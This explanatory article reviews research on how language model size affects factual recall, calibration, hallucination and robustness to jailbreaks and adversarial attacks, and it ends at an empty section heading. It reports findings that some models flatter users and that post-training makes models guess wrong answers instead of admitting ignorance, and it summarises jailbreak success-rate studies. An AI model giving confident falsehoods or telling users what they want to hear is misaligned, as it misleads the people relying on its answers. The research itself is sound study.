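# How model size relates to factual reliability and resistance to manipulation

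## What model size is and how its effects are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine its predictions. Current models range from a few hundred million parameters to more than a trillion. Larger models cost more to train and run, and they generally contain more knowledge and solve harder problems. There is no single answer to whether they also produce fewer false statements or are harder to manipulate, because reliability includes several properties that do not all change in the same direction as models grow.

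*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sorted published findings by type of risk. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, tended to improve with size. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, tended to get worse. Findings on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse, were mixed. Most of the comparisons used only two to five sizes from one family of models, which is weak evidence for any curve relating size to risk.

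### Parameters, training and answers

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths make up nearly all of the model's parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue text but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It learns these behaviors in post-training, when developers fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program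 can verify.

The network's immediate output is a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. A standard formula turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Whoever runs the model can set the temperature $T$. Low values concentrate the probability on the top-scoring token, and high values spread it out. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

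The way software picks each token from a model's probabilities affects test results. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns 60% probability to Canberra, 30% to Sydney and the rest to other answers. Software that always picks the most likely token will answer correctly every time, while software that samples at random from those probabilities will be wrong 40% of the time on average. Evaluators can also test a model without having it generate text. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) computed the probability of each option in a multiple-choice test and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different error rates even when both are done correctly.

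### What else grows with size

Developers who enlarge a model usually train it on more text as well, and training compute, the total arithmetic that training takes, rises with both. But models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of compute. Wei and colleagues list two DeepMind models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion, that took almost the same compute (546 and 563 zettaFLOPs, a zettaFLOP being $10^{21}$ operations) because Chinchilla was trained on several times as much text. Which of the two is "larger" depends on how an author uses the word. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean more training compute, whether from parameters or from data.

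A common formula for a model's prediction error, or loss, keeps the two apart:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ the error that remains however large both become. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted versions of this formula to 52 public models. Across those models $N$ and $D$ rise together, so the fit can attribute an improvement to either one. The kind of training text also matters. On a set of programming problems, the exponent $\beta$, which sets how quickly error falls as data is added, dropped from 0.45 to 0.18 when the training mixture contained no code.

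General capability is an even looser proxy for size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests because of better training. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and this extra computation at the time of use, rather than to size alone. Such reasoning can erase a size effect. When Wei and colleagues showed models a worked example with its steps written out, accuracy on one logic task came close to 100% at every size they tested.

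### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many current models are instead mixtures of experts. Each layer holds a number of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and uses only the best few. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

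where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the token, $E_i$ an expert, and $g_i$ the weight the router gives it. Total parameters count everything. Active parameters count the chosen experts plus the parts that are always in use, and they set the running cost: about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025).

A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI previewed in October 2026, has one trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Product names are not a reliable guide to either count. According to Mistral AI, Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active ones, with 4 of its 128 experts active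 for each token. A dense 14-billion-parameter model uses more than twice as many parameters per token as Mistral Small 4 but stores less than an eighth as many.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many small mixtures on the same 125 billion tokens, varying total and active parameters separately. As they added experts without using more of them per token, scores on trivia questions kept rising, but scores on school mathematics rose and then fell. One reason is that the larger models had less training data per parameter. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answering time removed the pattern. In Li's much more varied set of released mixtures, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters for 41%, which fits the idea that stored facts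 take up room. Total parameters are therefore the better measure for knowledge, while reasoning depends on both counts and on the amount of data.

### The shapes a trend can take

As models grow, a property can improve, stay flat, or get worse. Researchers call the last pattern inverse scaling. Performance can also fall and then recover, which is a U-shaped trend, or rise and then fall, which is an inverted U.

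McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. They gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. In one winning task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error. Small models tended to copy the sentence faithfully, while larger ones more often corrected the error. Wei and colleagues then tried all 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose with model size (a U shape), and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues guess, but did not test, that medium-sized models become good enough to do an easier, wrong task, such as correcting the sentence, and that only the largest can ignore this distractor and follow the instruction.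 The U shape does not mean that the problem has gone away, since on many of those six tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

Smooth curves are the minority. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that a simple linear trend fit closely in 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setting could change the trend completely. According to the review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a better choice of metric removes some of this irregularity, but not all.

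Anyone who searches through enough tasks will also find some reversals. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) picks out 115 problems, 7.7% of 1,485, on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion and above. It then reports a negative correlation between size and accuracy on those 115. That correlation is nearly guaranteed, because the problems were selected for showing that pattern. McKenzie and colleagues were more careful and checked each contest entry against private models that the contestants could not see.

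### Three ways to compare sizes

The clearest way to isolate the effect of size is to train models of several sizes in the same way. The Pythia family, built for research, has ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned these models into classifiers and attacked them by adding short strings of optimised tokens to the input. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a word-length task, size made no visible difference. Differences in training data cannot explain these results, so the effect of size (or of the compute that necessarily grows with it) varies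 by task. The drawback of this design is that it differs from how models are used in practice, because Pythia is old and weak by current standards and sorting emails is very different from answering questions.

Released families are closer to what people use. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found smaller differences between sizes. But Alibaba has not published the training text, much of which was generated by larger models, and the models went through several stages of post-training. Models in the same family can also differ in design. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presents dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 675 billion. A comparison within a family shows how one developer's products differ, and the pattern may change in the next generation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini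 models for sycophancy, with higher scores worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash scored 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Size alone does not explain this reversal, so a change in training is the more likely cause, although Google has not disclosed one.

Mixed collections pool many models from different developers, covering a wide range of sizes. Li used 93 open models from 19 vendors, spanning 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that size accounted for 91% of the variation in factual recall. A relation that strong is hard to attribute to the quirks of a few developers. Weaker relations are much harder to interpret because post-training and release date vary along with size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises pooled analyses for overlooking systematic differences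 between families.

### A weak result, worked through

A small, mixed collection of models can show little about the effect of size. One example is the set of seven models tested in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Each model answered 250 jailbreak prompts once, at a temperature of 0.7, and another model graded the answers. The attack success rate is the share of answers graded harmful or partly harmful.

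| Model | Developer | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | Google | 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | Microsoft | 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Meta | 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% |

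The rank correlation between size and attack success is −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is weak evidence that larger models are safer, because if size were unrelated to attack success, seven models would still produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight (p = 0.12). With so few models, only a correlation of magnitude roughly 0.75 or more would pass the usual 5% threshold. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their data are too limited to show this. A sample of seven could have revealed only a very strong relation, and the models' sizes differ by less than a factor of five.

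The 3B Llama resisted more attacks than the 7B Mistral, and attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral as against a Qwen model of the same size. Something other than parameter count caused the gap between Mistral and Qwen, most likely post-training.

The grading is also questionable. The grader was Phi-4, one of the seven models, and nobody has yet validated it against human judgments. Ranking the models only by fully harmful answers, from the same table, makes the correlation positive, at about 0.32. A cruder grader that looked for stock refusal phrases put Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

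### Two questions to ask of every result

For the seven models, the study held the prompts and sampling settings fixed, but nothing about how the developers built the models. Canale's own experiment was better controlled because it applied the same training recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how much compute each model needed to bring a fault below a set level. It did not control Alibaba's earlier training of the models.

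The effect of model size can look large or small depending on whether the change is absolute or relative. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of prompts at 1 billion parameters and 14.5% at 27 billion. Unsafe answers rose by 8.3 percentage points, which more than doubled their rate but reduced the rate of safe answers by only about 9%. The starting point matters just as much. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Howe and colleagues tested refused only 56% of harmful requests, against 98% for the largest. They therefore counted an attack as successful only where the model had refused beforehand, because otherwise requests it would have answered anyway would have counted as successes. In Canale's experiment, the result depended heavily on the choice of target. The compute needed to reach a fixed target for false answers hardly changed between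 the smallest model and one 144 times its size, but most of that advantage for the larger models disappeared when the target was set relative to each model's initial error rate.

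## How many facts a model can store

Knowledge of isolated facts depends on model size more directly than any other aspect of reliability does. A model can add two numbers it has never seen together because one rule covers every case, but no rule gives the year a particular college opened. Unless that year can be inferred from something else in the training text, the model must either store it in its parameters or guess. Li calls such facts incompressible because no improvement in design or training can reduce the storage they need below a certain number of bits.

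Picking one of $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of roughly 500 possibilities, so it takes about 9 bits ($2^9 = 512$). Context can narrow the range a little, since a computer museum can't date from 1600, but the model still needs the remaining bits to identify the exact year.

### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training models of many sizes from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Because they had drawn these details at random, they knew how much information the data contained and could calculate the least a model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Measured capacity was about 2 bits per parameter across model sizes, depths and widths.

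That figure holds only under favourable conditions. Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When irrelevant text outnumbered useful text seven to one, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the start of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

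Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn and so have to be memorised in full. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each string contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings when using the trained model. The saving grew as they added strings, then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision doubled the size of each parameter but raised capacity by only 9%.

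Morris and colleagues measured memorisation of random strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can recall when questioned, so their lower estimate is probably the better guide to factual reliability. Applying either estimate to a commercial model requires extrapolation. The largest model in the random-string experiment had 20 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times that size.

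| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 16 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 28.8 billion bits | 252 billion bits |
| Founding years at 9 bits each (2 bits per parameter) | 1.8 billion | 15.6 billion |
| Founding years at 9 bits each (3.6 bits per parameter) | 3.2 billion | 28 billion |

The last two rows are far too high as counts of usable facts, because 9 bits pay for the year and nothing else. The model also has to store which institution the year belongs to. For $N$ people drawn from $N_0$ possible names, with $K$ attributes that can each take $D$ values, Allen-Zhu and Li's formula comes to roughly

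$$N\log_2\frac{N_0}{N} + NK\log_2 D$$

bits, plus a smaller amount for the lists of possible values. The first term is the cost of the names. In their data there are 160 million possible names, so with a million people each name costs about 7 bits and the personal details about 48. The place of work adds nothing per person, because it follows from the employer. Real names are less regular than names assembled from fixed lists and should cost more. The same parameters must also hold grammar, vocabulary and every skill the model has.

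Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Real models of that size store much less, probably because most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text and are surrounded by a great deal of other material. The number of facts a model stores therefore depends as much on how often they appear in training as on the model's capacity.

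### Rare facts and the logarithm of size

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People given the relevant background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, which is good evidence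 that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size ($R^2 = 0.98$). If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human performance. The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ instead, and the estimate depends heavily on the model family and the question set, so neither number is a usable forecast. The models are also several generations old, though the logarithmic relationship has held up better than these estimates.

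It may seem odd that storage grows in proportion to size while accuracy grows only with its logarithm. The uneven frequency of facts explains it. Suppose the $r$-th most common fact gets mentions in proportion to $1/r$, a pattern known as Zipf's law, and a model with $N$ parameters stores the $cN$ most common facts out of $R$. If a test asks about facts as often as people mention them, the share answered correctly is

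$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{cN} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{R} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln (cN)}{\ln R}$$

Ten times the parameters hold ten times the facts, but the added facts are rarer and come up less often, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. (Li's version of the argument has the number of stored facts growing logarithmically. Strictly, it is the share of questions answered that does so.)

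A model may not have stored every fact about a famous subject. In Li's data, models could name prominent institutions and places 73% of the time but gave their founding years only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the two rates were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge by name, but few say when it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict. They did worse on those of towns, perhaps because a town's founding date usually appears only in the history section of its encyclopedia entry.

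### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li's benchmark, first posted in April 2026 and since revised, tests this relation more broadly than any earlier work. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly the easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. The score is the share of correct answers in each tier, averaged over the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions.

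For the 93 open models introduced earlier, the best-fitting line is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

with $N$ the total parameters in billions and an $R^2$ of 0.91. A typical 8-billion-parameter model should therefore score about 39% and a 70-billion one about 54%. Nearly nine times the storage buys 15 percentage points. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference on average. Across 30 pairs of the same model with and without reasoning, the gain was 2.3 points, and it disappeared in the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact, but it does not supply one that was never stored.

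Individual models deviate widely from the line. Li's 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a score typical of a 100-billion-parameter model could come from one with about 30 to 320 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B scored like a model more than three times its size, while its Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like one with 18 billion. Some of this scatter arises because models differ in how readily they answer "I don't know", which the scoring treats as not knowing the fact.

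Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments support Li's finding that total parameters matter more than active ones for factual recall. A mixture with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token but had only 1.3 times less capacity than a dense model of the same total size. But the gap between total and active parameters in Li's data is smaller than the $R^2$ values suggest. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's first version, points out that most of the mixtures have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers $R^2$. Measured by the typical error in guessing a model's size, active parameters did only about 13% worse than total parameters.

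The same reanalysis found more serious problems. Li's code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method cannot reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. These estimates are too unstable to use, but the link between size and score held up much better. With the rounding removed, size still explained about 82% of the variation in scores among open models.

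### Did the choice of questions favour large models?

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the fourth tier if the fourth landmark answered it correctly and the third did not. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that such questions are usually ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates.

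Some of those questions were surely bad, but the filter also removes genuine cases where a small model has a fact that a larger one lacks, so the benchmark cannot show how common such cases are. Part of the straight line also comes from the method. Each landmark with a published size is 4 to 15 times larger than the one below it, and every tier counts equally, so each such step up in size adds about one tier's worth of points. A different mix of easy and hard questions would change the slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in size.

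Li replies that the fit barely changes when each landmark model is left out in turn. This is limited reassurance, because the landmarks had already influenced which questions were kept. A better defence is that four of the five open landmarks are Qwen models, yet the questions that separate them also rank models from 18 other vendors roughly by size. That should not happen if the filter had merely picked up quirks of Qwen's training. The trend also appears in tests that Li did not filter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, size explained 90% of the variation in published scores, though for only ten models. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern years earlier with ordinary trivia. Filtering the questions probably makes the relation look tidier and steeper than it is, but is unlikely to have created it.

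### The Densing Law

Reasoning and coding skills behave very differently. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{N}$$

where $N$ is its actual number of parameters and $\hat N$ the number that a standard reference model would need for the same test score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues scored 29 open base models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months before it. A later announcement, Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, put the doubling time at 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025.

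Li tested whether factual knowledge also follows the Densing Law, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The law predicts 1.29 points. The reanalysis also found no gain in the first version's data, both when controlling for vendor and model family and when excluding the open landmark models.

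Models may still be getting slowly better at storing facts, even though Li detected no gain. The upper end of Li's confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, which is what a model would gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters. The interval rules out progress at the Densing Law's rate, which doubles effective size every 3.5 months and so multiplies it nearly elevenfold in a year.

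The comparison is also a little unfair, because the Densing Law describes the best model at each date and Li's regression describes the average one. Li's analysis of published scores avoids this by treating every benchmark in the same way:

| Benchmark | Content | Change per month at fixed size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | +1.99 points | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | +0.82 points | 25 |
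| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | +0.58 points | 30 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | +0.03 points | 10 |

Small models have improved fastest on the tests that depend most on reasoning. A recent small model can therefore match an older large one at mathematics, but its size still limits how many facts it can store. Training it on a larger model's answers does not raise that limit.

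### Recognising a subject and getting the details right

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words, rather than short answers that test one fact at a time. The subjects were people, places and works picked at random from Wikidata, and each request named three details to include, such as an actor's place of birth. Software first compared each answer with a description of the subject to check that the model had the right one, then checked the three details in the answers that passed.

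Among models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, 54.8% of attempted answers failed the first check, compared with 11.9% for the larger proprietary models. That is a fall of nearly four fifths, while errors in the details only halved, from about 52% to 27%. Roughly 40% of the stronger models' answers still got exactly one of the three details wrong, though this includes details that were omitted rather than misstated. The smaller improvement on details fits Li's finding about names and founding years, since almost every text about a subject helps a model recognise it, but only a few contain any given detail.

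The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the second check covers only answers that passed the first. It therefore tests small models on the details of mostly well-known subjects, while also testing large models on obscure ones that the small models failed to recognise. The large models' advantage in details would probably be wider if all the models were tested on the same subjects.

Developers do not publish the sizes of most proprietary models, so the clearest comparison is within Meta's Llama 3.1 family. As model size increased from 8 to 405 billion parameters, failures to identify the subject fell from 43.6% to 10.9%, and errors in the details fell from 52.5% to 27.5%. Models of almost the same size can still differ widely. Llama-3.3-70B failed to identify the subject in 27% of attempted answers, and Qwen2.5-72B in 55%. The difference must come from their training, including the text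 used and the circumstances in which they were trained to decline to answer.

### Looking facts up

All these tests measure what a model can recall unaided. A model with a search tool can read the answer instead, so its storage limit matters much less. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models of up to 20 billion parameters the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically. It rose most for rare facts, which became easier than common ones.

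When an ordinary search program supplied three paragraphs from Wikipedia, the models still did better at every level of rarity, and again gained most on the rarest facts. Size therefore helps factual recall most when a model answers from memory. However, the search program was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when the fact was rare.

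## Wrong answers where the model lacks the knowledge

A model asked for a fact it has not stored can decline to answer or produce something plausible. This situation arises less often with larger models because they store more facts, but models with equal knowledge can differ widely in how often they decline. In tests by Robertson and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each described the right subject in response to 38.8% of requests. Llama described the wrong thing for 30% and declined the other 31%, while Gemma described the wrong thing for 59% and declined fewer than 3%.

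### Four ways to count errors

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, built a benchmark to separate knowledge from guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without a search tool. The prompt tells them that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$), which gives three measures:

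$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A fourth measure, wrong answers per 100 questions, equals accuracy (in percent) minus the net score. It also equals the percentage of questions not answered correctly multiplied by the hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this version, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it doesn't answer correctly, 22/32, or about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination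 rate of 11%. If $A$ is its accuracy, then $A - 0.11(1-A) = 0.54$, so it gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable gives 9 more right answers than Carbon but has a lower net score because it also gives 17 more wrong ones.

The table adds four models from the first version, with the missing values worked out in the same way. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the revised set is harder.

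| Model | Version | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 | 24% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 48% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 | 58% |
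| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 | 56% |

A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong more often than right when it answers. This was true of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate of any model when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Fable 5.1's rate is more than twice as high, yet both models give 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, because Haiku knew far fewer of the answers and so had many more chances to be wrong.

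These figures don't reflect everyday use, because OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions and Jackson and colleagues kept those hard enough to challenge leading models. Grading is also strict, so some near misses count as errors. Under the grader's instructions, for example, "1.5" is incorrect when the right version number is "1.5.0". Contamination seems a smaller worry. A tenth of the original questions are public, but across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions are almost identical (a correlation of 0.991).

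### What happens as open models grow

The benchmark's evidence on size comes from open models. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with total parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Two fairly small models from the chip company NVIDIA, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than others of similar or larger size. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the Artificial Analysis article that launched the benchmark, reports that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on net score. The Kimi models had higher accuracy, but Llama's hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time.

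Results from 2026 are even more scattered. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, quotes hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, with 753 billion. The post takes this as evidence against very large models, but comparing two models from different developers cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. A later copy of the leaderboard for the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* put the tiny MiniCPM5-1B at the top, with a rate of 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, which takes very little knowledge.

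If the hallucination rate stays the same as models grow, wrong answers still fall because larger models have fewer gaps in their knowledge. On Li's fitted line, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models have 39% and 54% accuracy. If both guessed wrongly on 60% of the questions they could not answer correctly, the smaller model would give 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and the larger one 28. The larger model's hallucination rate would have to reach about 80% for it to give as many wrong answers as the smaller one. Hallucination rates commonly differ that much between models, so a well-informed model that guesses freely can easily produce more falsehoods than a smaller one that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

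### The 2024 finding that larger models avoid less

The best-known evidence that models become less reliable as they grow comes from an earlier generation of models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT line, ten from Meta's LLaMA line and twelve from the BLOOM family. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. They asked each question in 15 wordings. Software sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covered refusals, admissions of ignorance and any text that did not answer the question.

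Accuracy rose across each model family, as expected. Avoidance fell, almost to zero in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance also did not increase reliably on harder questions, where a cautious model would decline more often. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the science questions. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could tell were difficult.

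Post-training caused a large part of the change. Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models that differed only in whether the developer had added post-training, and the post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and made many more errors. In the GPT line, the last of the original base models and the three post-trained models that followed it all had 175 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the differences among those four. Among the base models, wrong answers also rose considerably with size, measured here by training compute.

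Zhou and colleagues' most striking chart shows wrong answers as a share of failures (wrong or avoided answers), $i/(a+i)$, which is nearly the same as the hallucination rate. This share can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a small model gets 20 right, avoids 40 and gets 40 wrong, while a large one gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. The share rises from 50% to 83%, even though the large model gives 15 fewer wrong answers. This weakens the chart as evidence but does not refute the study, because Zhou and colleagues also measured wrong answers as a share of all responses. By that measure, errors rose with scale among base models and did not fall among post-trained ones.

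A more serious problem is that avoidance included text that could not be read as an answer, which made up most of the avoidance by the early base models. When a larger model gives a wrong sum instead, it has become better at following the format of a question, and may not have become less cautious. The change still harms users, because they can mistake a wrong sum for a correct one but would not mistake gibberish for an answer. However, it is weak evidence that larger models are less able to recognise what they do not know. Among the post-trained models, Zhou and colleagues found that more of the remaining avoidance took the form of admitted ignorance, though not consistently and not enough to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

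The newest model in the study dates from 2023, and none of the 32 used search tools or long reasoning. Developers have since shown that models can improve without losing avoidance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a hallucination rate of 4% on the current version of AA-Omniscience. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the trend reflected developers' aims, since post-training usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

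### Why grading encourages guessing

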